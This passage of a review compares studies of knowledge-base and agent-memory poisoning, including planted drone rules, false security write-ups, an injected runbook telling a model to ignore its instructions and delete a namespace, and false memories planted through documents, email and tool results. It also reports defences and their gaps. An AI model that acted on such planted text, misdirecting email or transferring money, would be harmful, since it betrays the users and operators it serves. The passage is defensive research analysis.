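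Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, tested a library of 60 rules in a military simulation where a language model directs three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot to guard gates. The library has 20 rules each on workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. For each order from an operator, the software retrieves the three most similar rules and gives them to the model.

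The attacker can add rules and knows which embedding model the system uses, but cannot change existing rules or see the operators' orders. Each planted rule tells every machine to gather at one gate, and is written in words common to most orders. This wording places the rule near the average of the likely questions, the target Ben-Tov and Sharif derived for attacks on a whole theme.

A single planted rule was retrieved into the model's context for 17 of 20 test orders, or 85%. For an order to secure all the gates, it ranked first with a similarity score of 0.8436, only slightly above the best legitimate rule's 0.8315. For a warning about an unknown vehicle at the west gate, it ranked third, which still placed an order to assemble at the north gate in the model's context.

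When Solanki and colleagues planted five rules, 7.7% of the enlarged library, an average of 2.65 planted rules reached the context. The average then levelled off as they planted up to 20 rules (25%), because the system retrieved only three rules and planted ones already filled 88% of those places. A system that retrieved ten rules would have more room for planted ones.

The percentages also make a small rulebook look harder to poison than it is. One rule in 61 is 1.6%, while PoisonedRAG's five texts for a question are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions library, but in both cases the attacker writes only a few entries. For a small rulebook, the number of entries the attacker must write is more useful than the percentage.

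Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as failed if any planted rule was in the model's context, regardless of what the model then ordered. They describe the result as corrupted mission decisions, but they don't report how often the machines left a gate unguarded. The 85% is therefore a retrieval rate and cannot be compared with PoisonedRAG's 97%, which is the rate of false answers.

Their defence, CLD-KB, checks each retrieved rule with two detectors before the model reads it. One learns a boundary around the embeddings of the 60 legitimate rules and flags anything outside it. The other uses the three categories. For a rule r and a category c, let d(r, c) be the distance from r to the nearest rule in that category. The detector computes

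spread(r) = max d(r, c) − min d(r, c),

taking the maximum and minimum over the three categories. A legitimate rule is close to others in its own category and further from the rest, so its spread is large. A planted rule that mixes the vocabulary of all three is about equally far from each, and its spread is small. If either detector flags a rule, the software deletes it from the library and moves on to the next candidate, until it has three clean ones.

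CLD-KB caught all 24 planted rules that the researchers had written and kept them out of the context, with no false alarms. It added about 7 milliseconds per mission. But Solanki and colleagues set the second detector's threshold at 0.17 after seeing that legitimate rules scored above 0.20 and planted ones below 0.15. The perfect score therefore shows that the two groups differ in this data, but it isn't an estimate of how the detector would perform on planted rules written by somebody else.

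The comparison with simpler detectors also gives little support to the category measure. A boundary detector alone caught all 24 planted rules and wrongly flagged one legitimate rule. CLD-KB flags a rule when either of its parts does, so adding a second detector cannot remove a false alarm. Its improvement from one false alarm to none must therefore come from a different setting of the boundary detector.

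An attacker could also write a rule that clearly belongs to one category. Solanki and colleagues expect the boundary detector to catch such rules but leave that test to future work. Both detectors would probably miss the analyst's false sentence, since it resembles other notes about the gateway.

The system contains a simpler safeguard, a verified copy of the rulebook. After the model has chosen its orders, a second model compares the rules in the context with this copy, and the researchers use the comparison to score each mission. An organisation with such a copy could load its rules directly from it. This is practical for 60 rules with a formal approval process, but much less so for thousands of saved searches that staff edit every day.

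### Claims that a security agent can check

*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) went beyond retrieval and measured whether false text changes what an agent does. The agents look for ways to exploit flaws in software, as a hired tester would, and consult write-ups in which other people explain how they solved a similar problem. The test library held 8,651 write-ups and was searched using both keywords and embeddings. The attacker publishes one false write-up and has no access to the agent or the system it is working on. The write-up makes a plausible but false technical claim and contains no commands to the model. Each false write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

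The main tests used 11 challenges from security contests, mostly documented in Korean, so that few English sources competed with the false write-up. In one set of runs, Park and colleagues put the write-up directly into the context along with the challenge's files, to test the model's judgement separately from the search. In another, the agent had to find the write-up through the normal search and could use its tools. Where necessary, the researchers withheld correct write-ups of the same challenge so that the false one was the only one in the library, which they call an information monopoly.

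The researchers counted the false claim as adopted only if the agent's strategy depended on it, not if the agent just repeated it in passing. Under an information monopoly, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro adopted it in all nine challenges reported for them, and Claude did so in all five reported for it. These totals cover only part of the 11-challenge set, so they are not overall success rates. Elsewhere in the study, agents rejected some false claims even when the write-up was directly in front of them.

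An agent that adopted a claim might dismiss a real flaw, chase one that did not exist, or identify the right flaw and attack it in a way that could not work. The first outcome resembles the night-shift colleague's mistake, because in both cases an apparently knowledgeable person has left a note giving reasons not to worry.

Park and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.6 with false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. It rejected the claims about three famous ones, in Jenkins, Log4j and Spring, on which models have had plenty of training material. The other eight became public after the model's training data ended. For seven of these, the model accepted a false claim that some protection in the software blocked the attack. It rejected the claim about the eighth, in the database Redis, by drawing on information about Redis's internals. An earlier model had accepted the same claim.

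To explain the pattern, they sort claims by the evidence the agent has against them:

- *Code-verifiable*: the files in front of the agent settle the matter. Agents almost never adopted these false claims.
- *Knowledge-verifiable*: the files do not settle it, but the model may know enough from training. Results varied from model to model.
- *Runtime-dependent*: the answer depends on how some outside component behaves, and neither the files nor the model's knowledge covers it. Agents adopted nearly all of these.

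The scheme is useful, but the results do not test it independently. For the real vulnerabilities, Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly by whether the model had adopted the claim, so the near-total adoption at the third level is partly a result of how the levels were assigned. One contest challenge also fits the scheme badly. The study lists its false claim, about how the database SQLite logs its writes, as runtime-dependent. All three model families adopted the claim when they received the write-up directly, but the agent in the full pipeline rejected it after finding code that contradicted it. Whether an agent can check a claim seems to depend on what it happens to look at as well as on the claim.

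None of the agents tried to establish the exact version of a component or test its behaviour. Those with tools might have been able to, so perhaps some of the claims counted as uncheckable could have been checked.

The analyst's claim about the scanner could fall at either end of this scheme. If the assistant can read an up-to-date list of approved scanners, it can use the list to refute the claim. Otherwise its training will not help, because no public text records which addresses one company's scanner uses. Newer models rejected some of the false claims about public software because they knew more about that software, but that kind of progress will not extend to facts that exist only inside a company.

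Park and colleagues also tested two defences. In *verification prompting*, the operator tells the agent to identify which claims it can and can't confirm from the available files. On five challenges where the agent had always adopted the false claim, adoption fell to zero or close to it, and the agents went back to a strategy based on the source code. This defence works only if the agent has source code or something similar to check. Without that, the agent may become more cautious, but it still lacks the right answer.

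The other defence retrieves several sources and compares them. Park and colleagues report that it substantially reduced adoption when the library contained correct write-ups, but they give no figures. It failed when the library had no write-up competing with the false one. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result for additional correct texts. Neither study tested an attacker who plants several false write-ups that agree with each other, which Park and colleagues name as a likely response.

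### A runbook that the model did not follow

In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) obtained the opposite result with an engineering assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of machines. The assistant collects logs and the current state of the machines, reads the team's runbooks, and proposes a cause and a next step. An attacker edits a runbook in the wiki or code repository that the assistant copies runbooks from. The edited runbook contains instructions for the model to ignore its earlier instructions and recommend deleting the namespace, the area that holds the running application.

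Patel and colleagues ran the assistant on a live test cluster where they had caused four kinds of fault, so they knew the correct diagnosis each time. The faults included a program that ran out of memory and a network rule that blocked traffic. The researchers repeated each fault five times under each of five configurations, which gave 100 analyses, all with one openly available model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In 80 of them, an ingest guard checked each runbook against a short list of patterns typical of injected commands. The researchers switched the guard off for the other 20.

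The guard rejected the false runbook all 80 times because the same text always matches the same pattern. In the 20 analyses without the guard, the runbook entered the context every time, but the model never recommended deleting the namespace. The share of correct diagnoses was also similar, at 85% with the guard off and 90% in the matching runs with it on. Patel and colleagues conclude that the guard prevented nothing in this experiment.

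Twenty refusals do not show that the risk is zero. The method that Patel and colleagues use for their other confidence intervals would give a range of 0% to about 16% for the true risk. That range assumes the trials were independent, but all 20 used the same runbook and the same model at its least random setting.

The wording of the runbook was also unusually blatant. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler version, presenting recreation of the namespace as standard practice, would get past their guard, but they did not test whether the model would follow it. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict *Poisoned Playbooks*, in which the false texts gave no orders and made claims that the agents could not easily refute. In TriFleetRCA, logs of the actual fault appeared alongside an instruction that made no sense for that fault. A false runbook that blamed the fault on something the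 logs did not record would be a closer comparison, but nobody in these studies tried one on an operations assistant.

TriFleetRCA gives a reason to expect trouble in that case. An early version did not collect the reason a program had stopped. The model named the wrong cause with a stated confidence of 0.8, because the remaining evidence pointed to it. A team that sends only low-confidence answers to a human for review would have missed the mistake.

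### Controlled conditions and working libraries

These experiments are useful because they let researchers change one thing at a time. When Patel and colleagues switch off the guard, or Park and colleagues add an instruction to verify claims, the faults and the false texts stay the same. A large change in the results is then good evidence that the change in the system caused it. Researchers can rarely make this comparison with records of real incidents, because nobody knows what the assistant would have answered without the bad entry.

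The rates are harder to apply to a working company. Most researchers choose questions with a single short answer because those are easy to score. A colleague on the night shift may ask something vaguer, such as whether anything looks unusual, and a planted claim could then affect only part of the answer. Researchers also don't usually test questions that the attacker could not foresee. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that 31 of 64 attack studies aim at unknown future questions or explore a library's contents, but only one of 15 evaluation studies centres on such targets.

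All the attackers described here can already write to the library or to a source that feeds it, so the success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting that access. If an outsider had a one in ten chance of getting a false note accepted, an attack that works 97% of the time once the note is in the library would succeed in slightly less than one attempt in ten. This reduction doesn't apply to the analyst, who may edit shared searches as part of the job. Controls on what enters a library have received little study. The same survey lists 42 attacks that plant material before retrieval, but only four defences that mainly protect the integrity and origin of the stored material.

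The test libraries also do not change. The large Wikipedia test used a copy from December 2018, and no editor could correct a planted passage during the test. In real use, vendors publish advisories and colleagues fix notes, so a false claim about a new vulnerability may be the only information available for just a few days. Park and colleagues expect the greatest danger in that early period, but they did not follow a library over time. A private note about a company's own scanner, however, could remain the only source on the subject for years.

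None of these experiments includes a colleague who reads the answer and decides what to do. An experienced engineer would probably question advice to delete a running application. Patel and colleagues cite an earlier Kubernetes deployment in which engineers trusted the system's diagnoses but were sceptical of its recommended fixes. The evidence may also be hard to check. When the fault was a blocked network, their own assistant named the right cause in all five runs with the widest search, but cited the wrong log lines each time. The night-shift colleague has even less to question, because the assistant offers a reassuring diagnosis and no fix.

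## Laboratory tests on memory that the assistant writes itself

In the tests on libraries, the attacker could plant a text directly, whereas a private memory is written by the assistant itself. Experiments from 2026 measure how often the assistant stores something false and later follows it, in some cases over dozens of sessions.

### How a session becomes a memory

Memory systems mostly use one of two arrangements. In the first, the model calls a memory tool to save information during the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues give ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples. In the second, a separate memory manager reads the session and selects what to keep. Mem0, an open-source memory system, works this way and runs on its own schedule, so the assistant has already read the document by the time Mem0 stores anything.

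Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, sort writes more finely, by what sets them off. They describe four channels:

- *Explicit instruction*: some text tells the assistant to remember something, and it does.
- *Standing policy*: the operator's instructions tell the assistant to save anything relevant, and the model judges what qualifies.
- *Compaction*: when a conversation grows too long or ends, the software condenses it and saves the summary.
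- *Experience to procedure*: the agent turns a task it has just finished into a reusable set of steps, often called a skill.

The analyst's sentence about the scanner contains no instruction to remember anything, so it would most likely enter a colleague's memory through a standing policy or compaction.

Dash and colleagues also list nine weaknesses that leave these channels open. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and treat trusted and untrusted text alike during compaction. The other five are in the surrounding software. Nothing checks a memory after the agent decides to save it and before it is saved, all sources share one context, and an outsider can trigger compaction with a long enough text. Nothing checks new skills either,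 and an agent that refines its skills with use will also refine a bad one. The list comes from studying how agents are built, and the experiments test kinds of attack without measuring each weakness separately.

### The first attacks and their test conditions

Two attacks started this line of work. AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, plants records in an agent's memory or knowledge base that steer its later actions. Its attacker can insert or change records directly, as *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out. MINJA, which Dong and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, does not require that access. Its attacker only submits ordinary-looking queries, chosen so that the agent's own record of how it handled them becomes the false memory. The attacker still needs to be able to query the agent, and the victim's later questions have to draw on the same store,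 so the attack mainly applies to memory shared between users.

The MINJA attack got its records stored more than 95% of the time and achieved its goal more than 70% of the time on three small models from 2024 and early 2025, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. TechRadar adds that these rates may be optimistic because, according to a January 2026 study of health-record agents, they came from idealised conditions.

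That study, *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), concerns agents that help clinicians query patient data, where a false memory could make the agent return the wrong patient's records. It notes that deployed systems, unlike those in the original tests, accumulate many legitimate queries, retrieve varying numbers of memories and serve many kinds of user. The accumulated queries probably matter most, because a planted memory, like a planted library entry, has to outrank the genuine ones on the same subject.

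### Planting a memory through a document

Unlike MINJA's attacker, the attacker in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments never talks to the assistant and works only through hidden text in a document that the user supplies. The researchers built 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory that the attacker wants stored. The documents came from 15 sources, including court cases, news articles, computer code and emails. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to influence the assistant's replies, for instance with an invented preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change how the assistant uses its tools.

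The researchers used the same wording for all the pairs. They found it by automated search on separate data, using models other than the six they tested. They counted a write as successful only if the stored memory kept the attacker's meaning.

| Model | Replies, memory tool | Actions, memory tool | Replies, separate manager | Actions, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
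| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out for storing only 6.5% of the 200 action memories with the memory tool (13, although the study's text gives the number as 15). When an attempt failed, the other models had usually just ignored it, while Claude more often refused it openly. But its resistance was narrower than the 6.5% suggests, since it stored nearly two thirds of the false memories aimed at its replies.

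The rates apply to a model together with its memory software. When the researchers ran GPT-5.5 in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's, it stored fewer false memories than in its own setup. Claude was still comparatively resistant to the action memories in more permissive setups, which suggests that its training accounts for part of the difference. Some of these setups use leaked or reconstructed prompts, so they only approximate the commercial products.

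Wording mattered just as much. On GPT-5.4 with the memory tool, the optimised wording got 99.4% of the reply memories stored, while an older attack, which hides the false memory in a made-up user review at the end of the document, got only 3.0%. A tester who had tried only the fake review would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was nearly safe. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, the same fake review worked 79% of the time.

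Pulipaka and colleagues also took a sample of attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the public websites. The false memory was stored in 24 of 25 cases on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi. This shows that laboratory successes carry over to the products. It is compatible with Claude's low rates in the table because the sample excluded attacks that had failed in the laboratory.

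### What a stored memory does later

For the later sessions, the researchers removed the document, placed the false memory among harmless ones and gave the assistant new requests, half of which were related to the false memory.

The study describes its main figure, 60–89%, in two incompatible ways. The abstract presents it as the share of agentic tests in which a retrieved memory led to the action the attacker wanted, while the introduction presents it as the rate at which the software retrieves the memories. The results table supports the abstract. For related requests in the action tests, the software retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time, and the assistant then acted on it 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also describes the figure as a rate among successful retrievals. The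 figure applies only to related requests; for unrelated ones, the assistants acted on a retrieved memory 6% to 17% of the time.

A model that stores false memories readily does not necessarily follow them. GPT-5.4 stored almost every false memory aimed at its replies, but only 42% of those it retrieved affected a related conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored far fewer but followed 69% of them. Its protection comes mostly from storing few false memories, so one that entered its memory by another route would influence it about as easily as it would the other models.

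Pulipaka and colleagues say the rates are high for related requests because the false memory resembles useful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. The assistant can follow it and still appear to do what the user asked. For example, when the night-shift colleague asks about the gateway, an answer based on a false note about the scanner still answers the question.

Over all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations, depending on the model, and in 3.0% to 66.0% of related action tests. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%. These end-to-end rates are a better guide than the rates for each step. Multiplying GPT-5.4's three step rates for related action requests gives 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.83, or about 79%, but no model's end-to-end rate on those requests exceeded 66.0%.

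Another language model scored the later sessions. Its scores matched human reviewers' judgments in 97.5% of the action cases they checked, but matched less closely on conversations, where it is harder to tell whether a memory has influenced a reply.

### Plain facts and the design of the agent

Most of these attacks depend on hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues compared instructions with plainer kinds of text in MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack. They tested two open agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of cases in which the agent stored the false memory. The second is the share of those stored memories that affected its behaviour in a later session.

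| What the agent reads | Channel | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.3%, then 44.2% | 42.7%, then 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply | Explicit instruction | 67.9%, then 13.8% | 76.0%, then 92.8% |
| A claim repeated throughout the material | Compaction | 45.1%, then 11.3% | 85.2%, then 69.9% |
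| A false fact, plainly stated | Standing policy | 8.3%, then 5.9% | 64.5%, then 42.1% |
| An invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.7%, then 11.7% | 73.3%, then 35.5% |
| A task that teaches a harmful procedure | Experience to procedure | not supported | 58.3%, then 61.7% |

Multiplying the two figures in each cell and averaging over the classes gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents used the same model, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES saves more freely and condenses its notes after only 2,200 characters. It also copies its stored memory into the context at the start of every session, so each memory is an always-loaded entry. OpenClaw loads memories only when the model searches for them.

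The plainly stated false fact is the closest match to the analyst's sentence. OpenClaw stored and later followed it in about 0.5% of cases, and HERMES did so in about 27%. An organisation could therefore reduce this risk considerably by choosing an agent that saves and loads less. However, HERMES saves freely to do better on long projects, so such an agent may do worse on them.

The researchers tested only one model, so the percentages may not hold for others. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, they also pasted the planted text into the context under a label and told the agent to treat it as untrusted external data. An agent in real use would fetch such text itself, often without a warning, so the actual rates for those cases could be higher.

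### The original entry and its descendants

An assistant that uses a false memory may write a new one based on it. The colleague's assistant might retrieve its note about scanner noise a week after storing it, give another reassuring answer and save a second note about the latest failures. Deleting the first note would leave the second in place.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how often an assistant retrieves poisoned entries from its memory. They call it *persistence* when the original poisoned session created or altered the entry, and *propagation* when a later session produced it. A single retrieval can involve both.

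Their benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a sequence of 3 to 60 tasks that an agent performs in separate sessions with one shared memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The researchers add the attacker's text once, usually to a tool result in the first task, and then let the agent continue. The attacker wants the agent to repeat a specific act later, such as sending a particular email, recommending a hotel or transferring $10.

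The table gives the results for the 93 trajectories in which all the tasks belong to one area of work. These tests used GPT-5.6-Luna and a text that the researchers had adapted to each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Text stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Attacker's act, share of later tasks | Runs affected at least once | Retrievals that include a descendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
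| A-MEM | Linked notes | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 62.8% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 37.3% |
| Letta | Core notes and searchable history | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 53.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 52.3% |

The last column adds the retrievals that came from propagation alone to those that involved both mechanisms. It indicates how much of the problem would have remained if someone had removed only the original entry just before retrieval. In A-MEM, nearly two thirds of the poisoned retrievals would still have included some of the attacker's text. The benchmark may understate propagation, because the agent writes new memories from a record that excludes retrieved ones. A product that summarises the whole context, including old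 memories, would have one more way to copy them.

The four systems that stored the text almost every time differed widely in how often it affected later tasks. Graphiti kept the full text of past sessions, but its search returned short statements of fact. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, these statements omitted the attacker's instruction. With three other models, Graphiti again had the lowest share of affected tasks, while the order of the other systems changed. When Letta ran with GLM-5.3-Flash, it retrieved the text for every later task, but the agent performed the attacker's act in only 15% of them.

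Before the researchers adapted the text, the action the attacker wanted occurred in 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks. Adapting it raised this rate by 2 to 31 percentage points, depending on the system. It also made first-session results a poor predictor of later ones. In Graphiti, the adapted text succeeded immediately in only 4.3% of runs but affected later tasks in 30.1%, so a security test that ended with the first session would have missed most of the attack's effect.

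The longer trajectories are relevant to the doubts about MINJA's test conditions. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations on average before the poisoned task, and mixed tasks from different areas. The attacker's act then occurred in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta, so ordinary use does crowd out false memories. But with Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, 45% of the runs still included at least one unwanted act. The share of runs is more worrying than the share of tasks if the act is a bank transfer, because even one can do harm.

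### Email as a way into memory

Outsiders can plant false information in the memory of an assistant that manages an inbox by sending it email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, July 2026) studies an attack of this kind, called GhostWriter. In its example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The attacker does this without accessing the memory store or talking to the agent.

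Researchers tested 16 attack scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, on five memory designs and four models. Each agent had first processed five simulated working days, so its memory already held genuine contacts, deadlines and meetings. The agents stored the attacker's content about 98% of the time. When they retrieved it, they acted on it an average of about 60% of the time.

Most of these agents save nearly everything that arrives, which mostly explains the 98%. The model gets no chance to refuse, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused in the experiments with documents. Mem0 and ExpeL are exceptions because they rewrite content before saving it, which sometimes removes the attacker's point. ExpeL also had the lowest rates of later use, at 28% to 63%. It stores examples of how earlier tasks went, and the model seems to treat examples as less authoritative than facts.

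GhostWriter is closer to the analyst's case than most of these attacks because many of its messages contain no orders. Torres and colleagues wrote each message in two versions, one with directives and one with false facts or polite requests. They used a ChatGPT model to check both for prompt injection with a published method called PromptArmor. It flagged 85% of the directives but only 6% of the other versions. Dash and colleagues found a smaller gap when they ran PromptArmor on their own cases. It caught 84% of the attacks with explicit commands or other recognisable patterns and 43% of those that looked like ordinary content.

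### Screening memories before and after storage

Torres and colleagues' own defence, AM-Sentry, assesses memories instead of looking for commands. One part applies one of three levels of strictness to decide whether to store a candidate memory. The other screens memories again when the software retrieves them.

The first level asks a language model only whether the information would be useful later. At the second level, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1: usefulness u, trustworthiness r, type t and origin o. Ordinary code then computes

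U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

and stores the memory only if U is above 0.4 and V, the measure of danger, is below 0.6. Instructions have a type score of 1, workflows 0.7, contact details 0.1 and facts 0. An internal message has an origin score of 0.8, and one from an untrusted sender 0.2.

With these values, a fact's danger score is 0 whoever sent it, because its type score is 0. The analyst's false claim would therefore pass that test even if it came from a stranger. The changed email address scores only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 when it comes from an untrusted sender. If the model rates the new address as essential, U is at least 0.6 even with no trust, and the software stores it. Consistent with this arithmetic, 70% to 84% of the poisoned memories still got through when Gemini 2.5 Flash was the judge.

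At the third level, a model assesses directly whether the content could change the agent's behaviour, and the content is rejected if the risk is too high. The model also scores the source, any contradiction with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. A second model then checks for signs that the message manipulated the first. On average, this let through 15% of the poisoned memories with three of the models, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which was less reliable at producing the required format. With the screen at retrieval added, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama. In the simulated office, answers matched the reference answers only slightly less well with these defences.

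Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and tested no attacker who knew about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested such an attacker against a different defence, an optimised warning in the system prompt. The warning cut the share of false reply memories that Kimi K2.6 stored to 6.2%, but the share rose to 64.6% after the researchers adapted the attack to the warning. With the same warning, the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at 0%. AM-Sentry also mostly assesses memories one at a time, and *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* describes an attack whose memories do damage only in combination.

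The analyst would be a harder case than an outside sender, because a colleague's note counts as an internal source, states a fact, and contradicts nothing unless the memory already holds the correct list of scanners.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Someone who lined up the published figures might conclude that GhostWriter, at 98%, is twice as dangerous as the attacks in MPBench, which average about 50%. Both figures measure whether a false memory was stored, but GhostWriter's agents saved almost everything, while OpenClaw and HERMES chose what to keep. The names of the measures add to the confusion:

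| Study | What counts as storing the memory | What counts as a later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | A stored memory with the attacker's meaning | Behaviour that reflects the memory, once it is in the context |
| Dash and colleagues | The same, called "attack success rate" | Behaviour that reflects the memory, once stored, called "retrieval success rate" |
| Yang and colleagues | Any trace of the text, even a fragment | The attacker's act, as a share of all later tasks |
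| Torres and colleagues | The attacker's content preserved in the store | Altered behaviour after retrieval |

Yang and colleagues also use the term "attack success rate", but they apply it to success in the session where the agent first reads the text, before memory is involved.

The figures also depend on which later requests are tested. Torres and colleagues make requests that the false memory directly concerns, whereas Yang and colleagues count every later task, including many to which the memory has little relevance. Both tested A-MEM and Letta, but the difference between their results is not evidence that either system changed. The attacks also received different amounts of tuning, and tuning alone raised GPT-5.4's storage rate from 3.0% to 99.4%.

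Comparisons within a study, such as the one between OpenClaw and HERMES, are much safer, because the researchers hold most of these things constant.

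## Studies of memory shared by several users or agents

A false entry in a private memory mostly affects one user's own answers, but in a shared memory the writer, the reader and the person harmed can all be different. The analyst writes the sentence about the scanner, the night-shift colleague's assistant reads it, and the person harmed may be a customer whose data the intruder takes.

A shared entry can also be right for the team that wrote it but wrong for another team that reads it. For example, two offices can use the same private address range for different machines. If the range belongs to a scanner in one office and to staff laptops in the other, the analyst's sentence is true only in the first office.

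### Local conventions reused as general rules

In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often honest entries cause this kind of error. In their opening example, several users share an agent that answers questions about a patient database. One user asks for the number of patients "last year" and correctly gets 0, the count for the calendar year. A second user asks the same question but adds that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent saves that exchange. When a third user asks the original question, the agent applies the second user's definition without saying so and wrongly answers 2 instead of 0.

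The researchers tested two systems, both running GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. It saves each question with the background knowledge and code it used, and retrieves the four most similar records as examples for answering a new question. They ran it on two public collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other system, MURMUR, simulates a team's Slack workspace and keeps all of every user's exchanges with the agent in the context, so each exchange is in effect an always-loaded entry.

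They wrote 34 conventions that made sense for the user who introduced them, and sorted them by what goes wrong when the agent reuses them:

- *Semantic*: the agent takes over one user's meaning of a term. After one user asks it to treat microbiology cultures as lab tests, another gets a wrong list of the most frequent lab tests.
- *Transformation*: the agent takes over one user's way of processing or presenting results. One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero", and another who asks for a number of hospital visits gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
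- *Procedural*: the agent takes over a way of working. One user counts each patient once, which changes the ranking for another who wants every procedure counted.

For each convention, the researchers chose up to three related tasks that the agent completed correctly without it, and ran each task three times with the convention in the shared memory. The table gives the share of runs in which the convention changed the result. The second figure in each cell is the share after they added a sanitiser, which rewrites each exchange before the agent saves it.

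| Data | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59%, then 28% | 69%, then 47% | 44%, then 41% | 60%, then 41% |
| eICU | 89%, then 63% | 67%, then 7% | 64%, then 50% | 71%, then 33% |
| Slack | 83%, then 0% | 20%, then 7% | 67%, then 7% | 57%, then 6% |

The overall rates of 57% to 71% show that GPT-4o, with another user's convention in front of it, often applied it without checking whether it suited the new user. They do not estimate how often a company's shared assistant makes such mistakes. EHRAgent's memory held only five records, including the convention, and the software retrieved four of them, so the convention was almost certain to reach the context. In a memory with thousands of records, it would have to outrank many more of them to be retrieved. The researchers also chose later tasks that resembled the convention, and several cells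 rest on only three conventions and at most 27 runs.

Many of the mistakes would be hard to notice. On eICU, almost every failure was a confident wrong answer. On MIMIC-III, whose 17 tables make the queries more complicated, the borrowed code often broke, and 41% of the failures produced no answer, so users could at least see that something had gone wrong.

The sanitiser is another call to GPT-4o, instructed to keep the core task and the facts, remove anything specific to one user, and save nothing if it cannot separate the two. It worked well on Slack, where the memory consists only of conversation. It helped less with EHRAgent because it cleaned the text of each record but left conventions in the code. In one case, a user asked only for the size of the change in a patient's respiration readings, and the agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The sanitiser removed this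 request from the saved question but left the code unchanged. A later user who wanted the change from the first reading to the last got 26 instead of −1. The method was wrong even for the first user, so the record passed on a coding error along with the preference.

On the hospital data, the sanitiser was least effective against procedural conventions, since they shape a whole program rather than one line. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest recording the user, task and scope of each entry and checking it again before the agent reuses it for someone else, but they did not test this. They also don't report how much useful material the sanitiser removed.

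### Biased judgements in shared trajectories

Agents can also share *trajectories*, records of how an agent handled a task. The trajectories worth keeping have to be judged, and any bias in that judgement can enter the store. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether such a bias affects a later agent that nobody has judged by the same standard.

The first agent wrote four answers to each of a set of open-ended questions, and an evaluator that favoured long answers chose one of the four to store. A second agent then answered questions with the stored answers as examples. Liu compared its behaviour with that of the same agent reading from a store that an unbiased evaluator had filled. The measure is

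Γ = W₁(scores with the biased store, scores with the clean store),

where W₁, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which one set of scores would have to shift to match the other. A value of 0 means that the biased store made no difference.

With DeepSeek V4-Chat, Γ was 13.18 (95% confidence interval 9.05 to 21.10) when the store kept the trajectories without loss. It fell to 2.03 when a model merged and summarised them, probably because summaries shorten long texts. Liu concludes that careful storage alone does not remove a bias already in the material.

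Liu also reports "no observed safe threshold". To look for one, Liu mixed biased and clean trajectories in different proportions:

| Biased share of the store | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Γ for length bias | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

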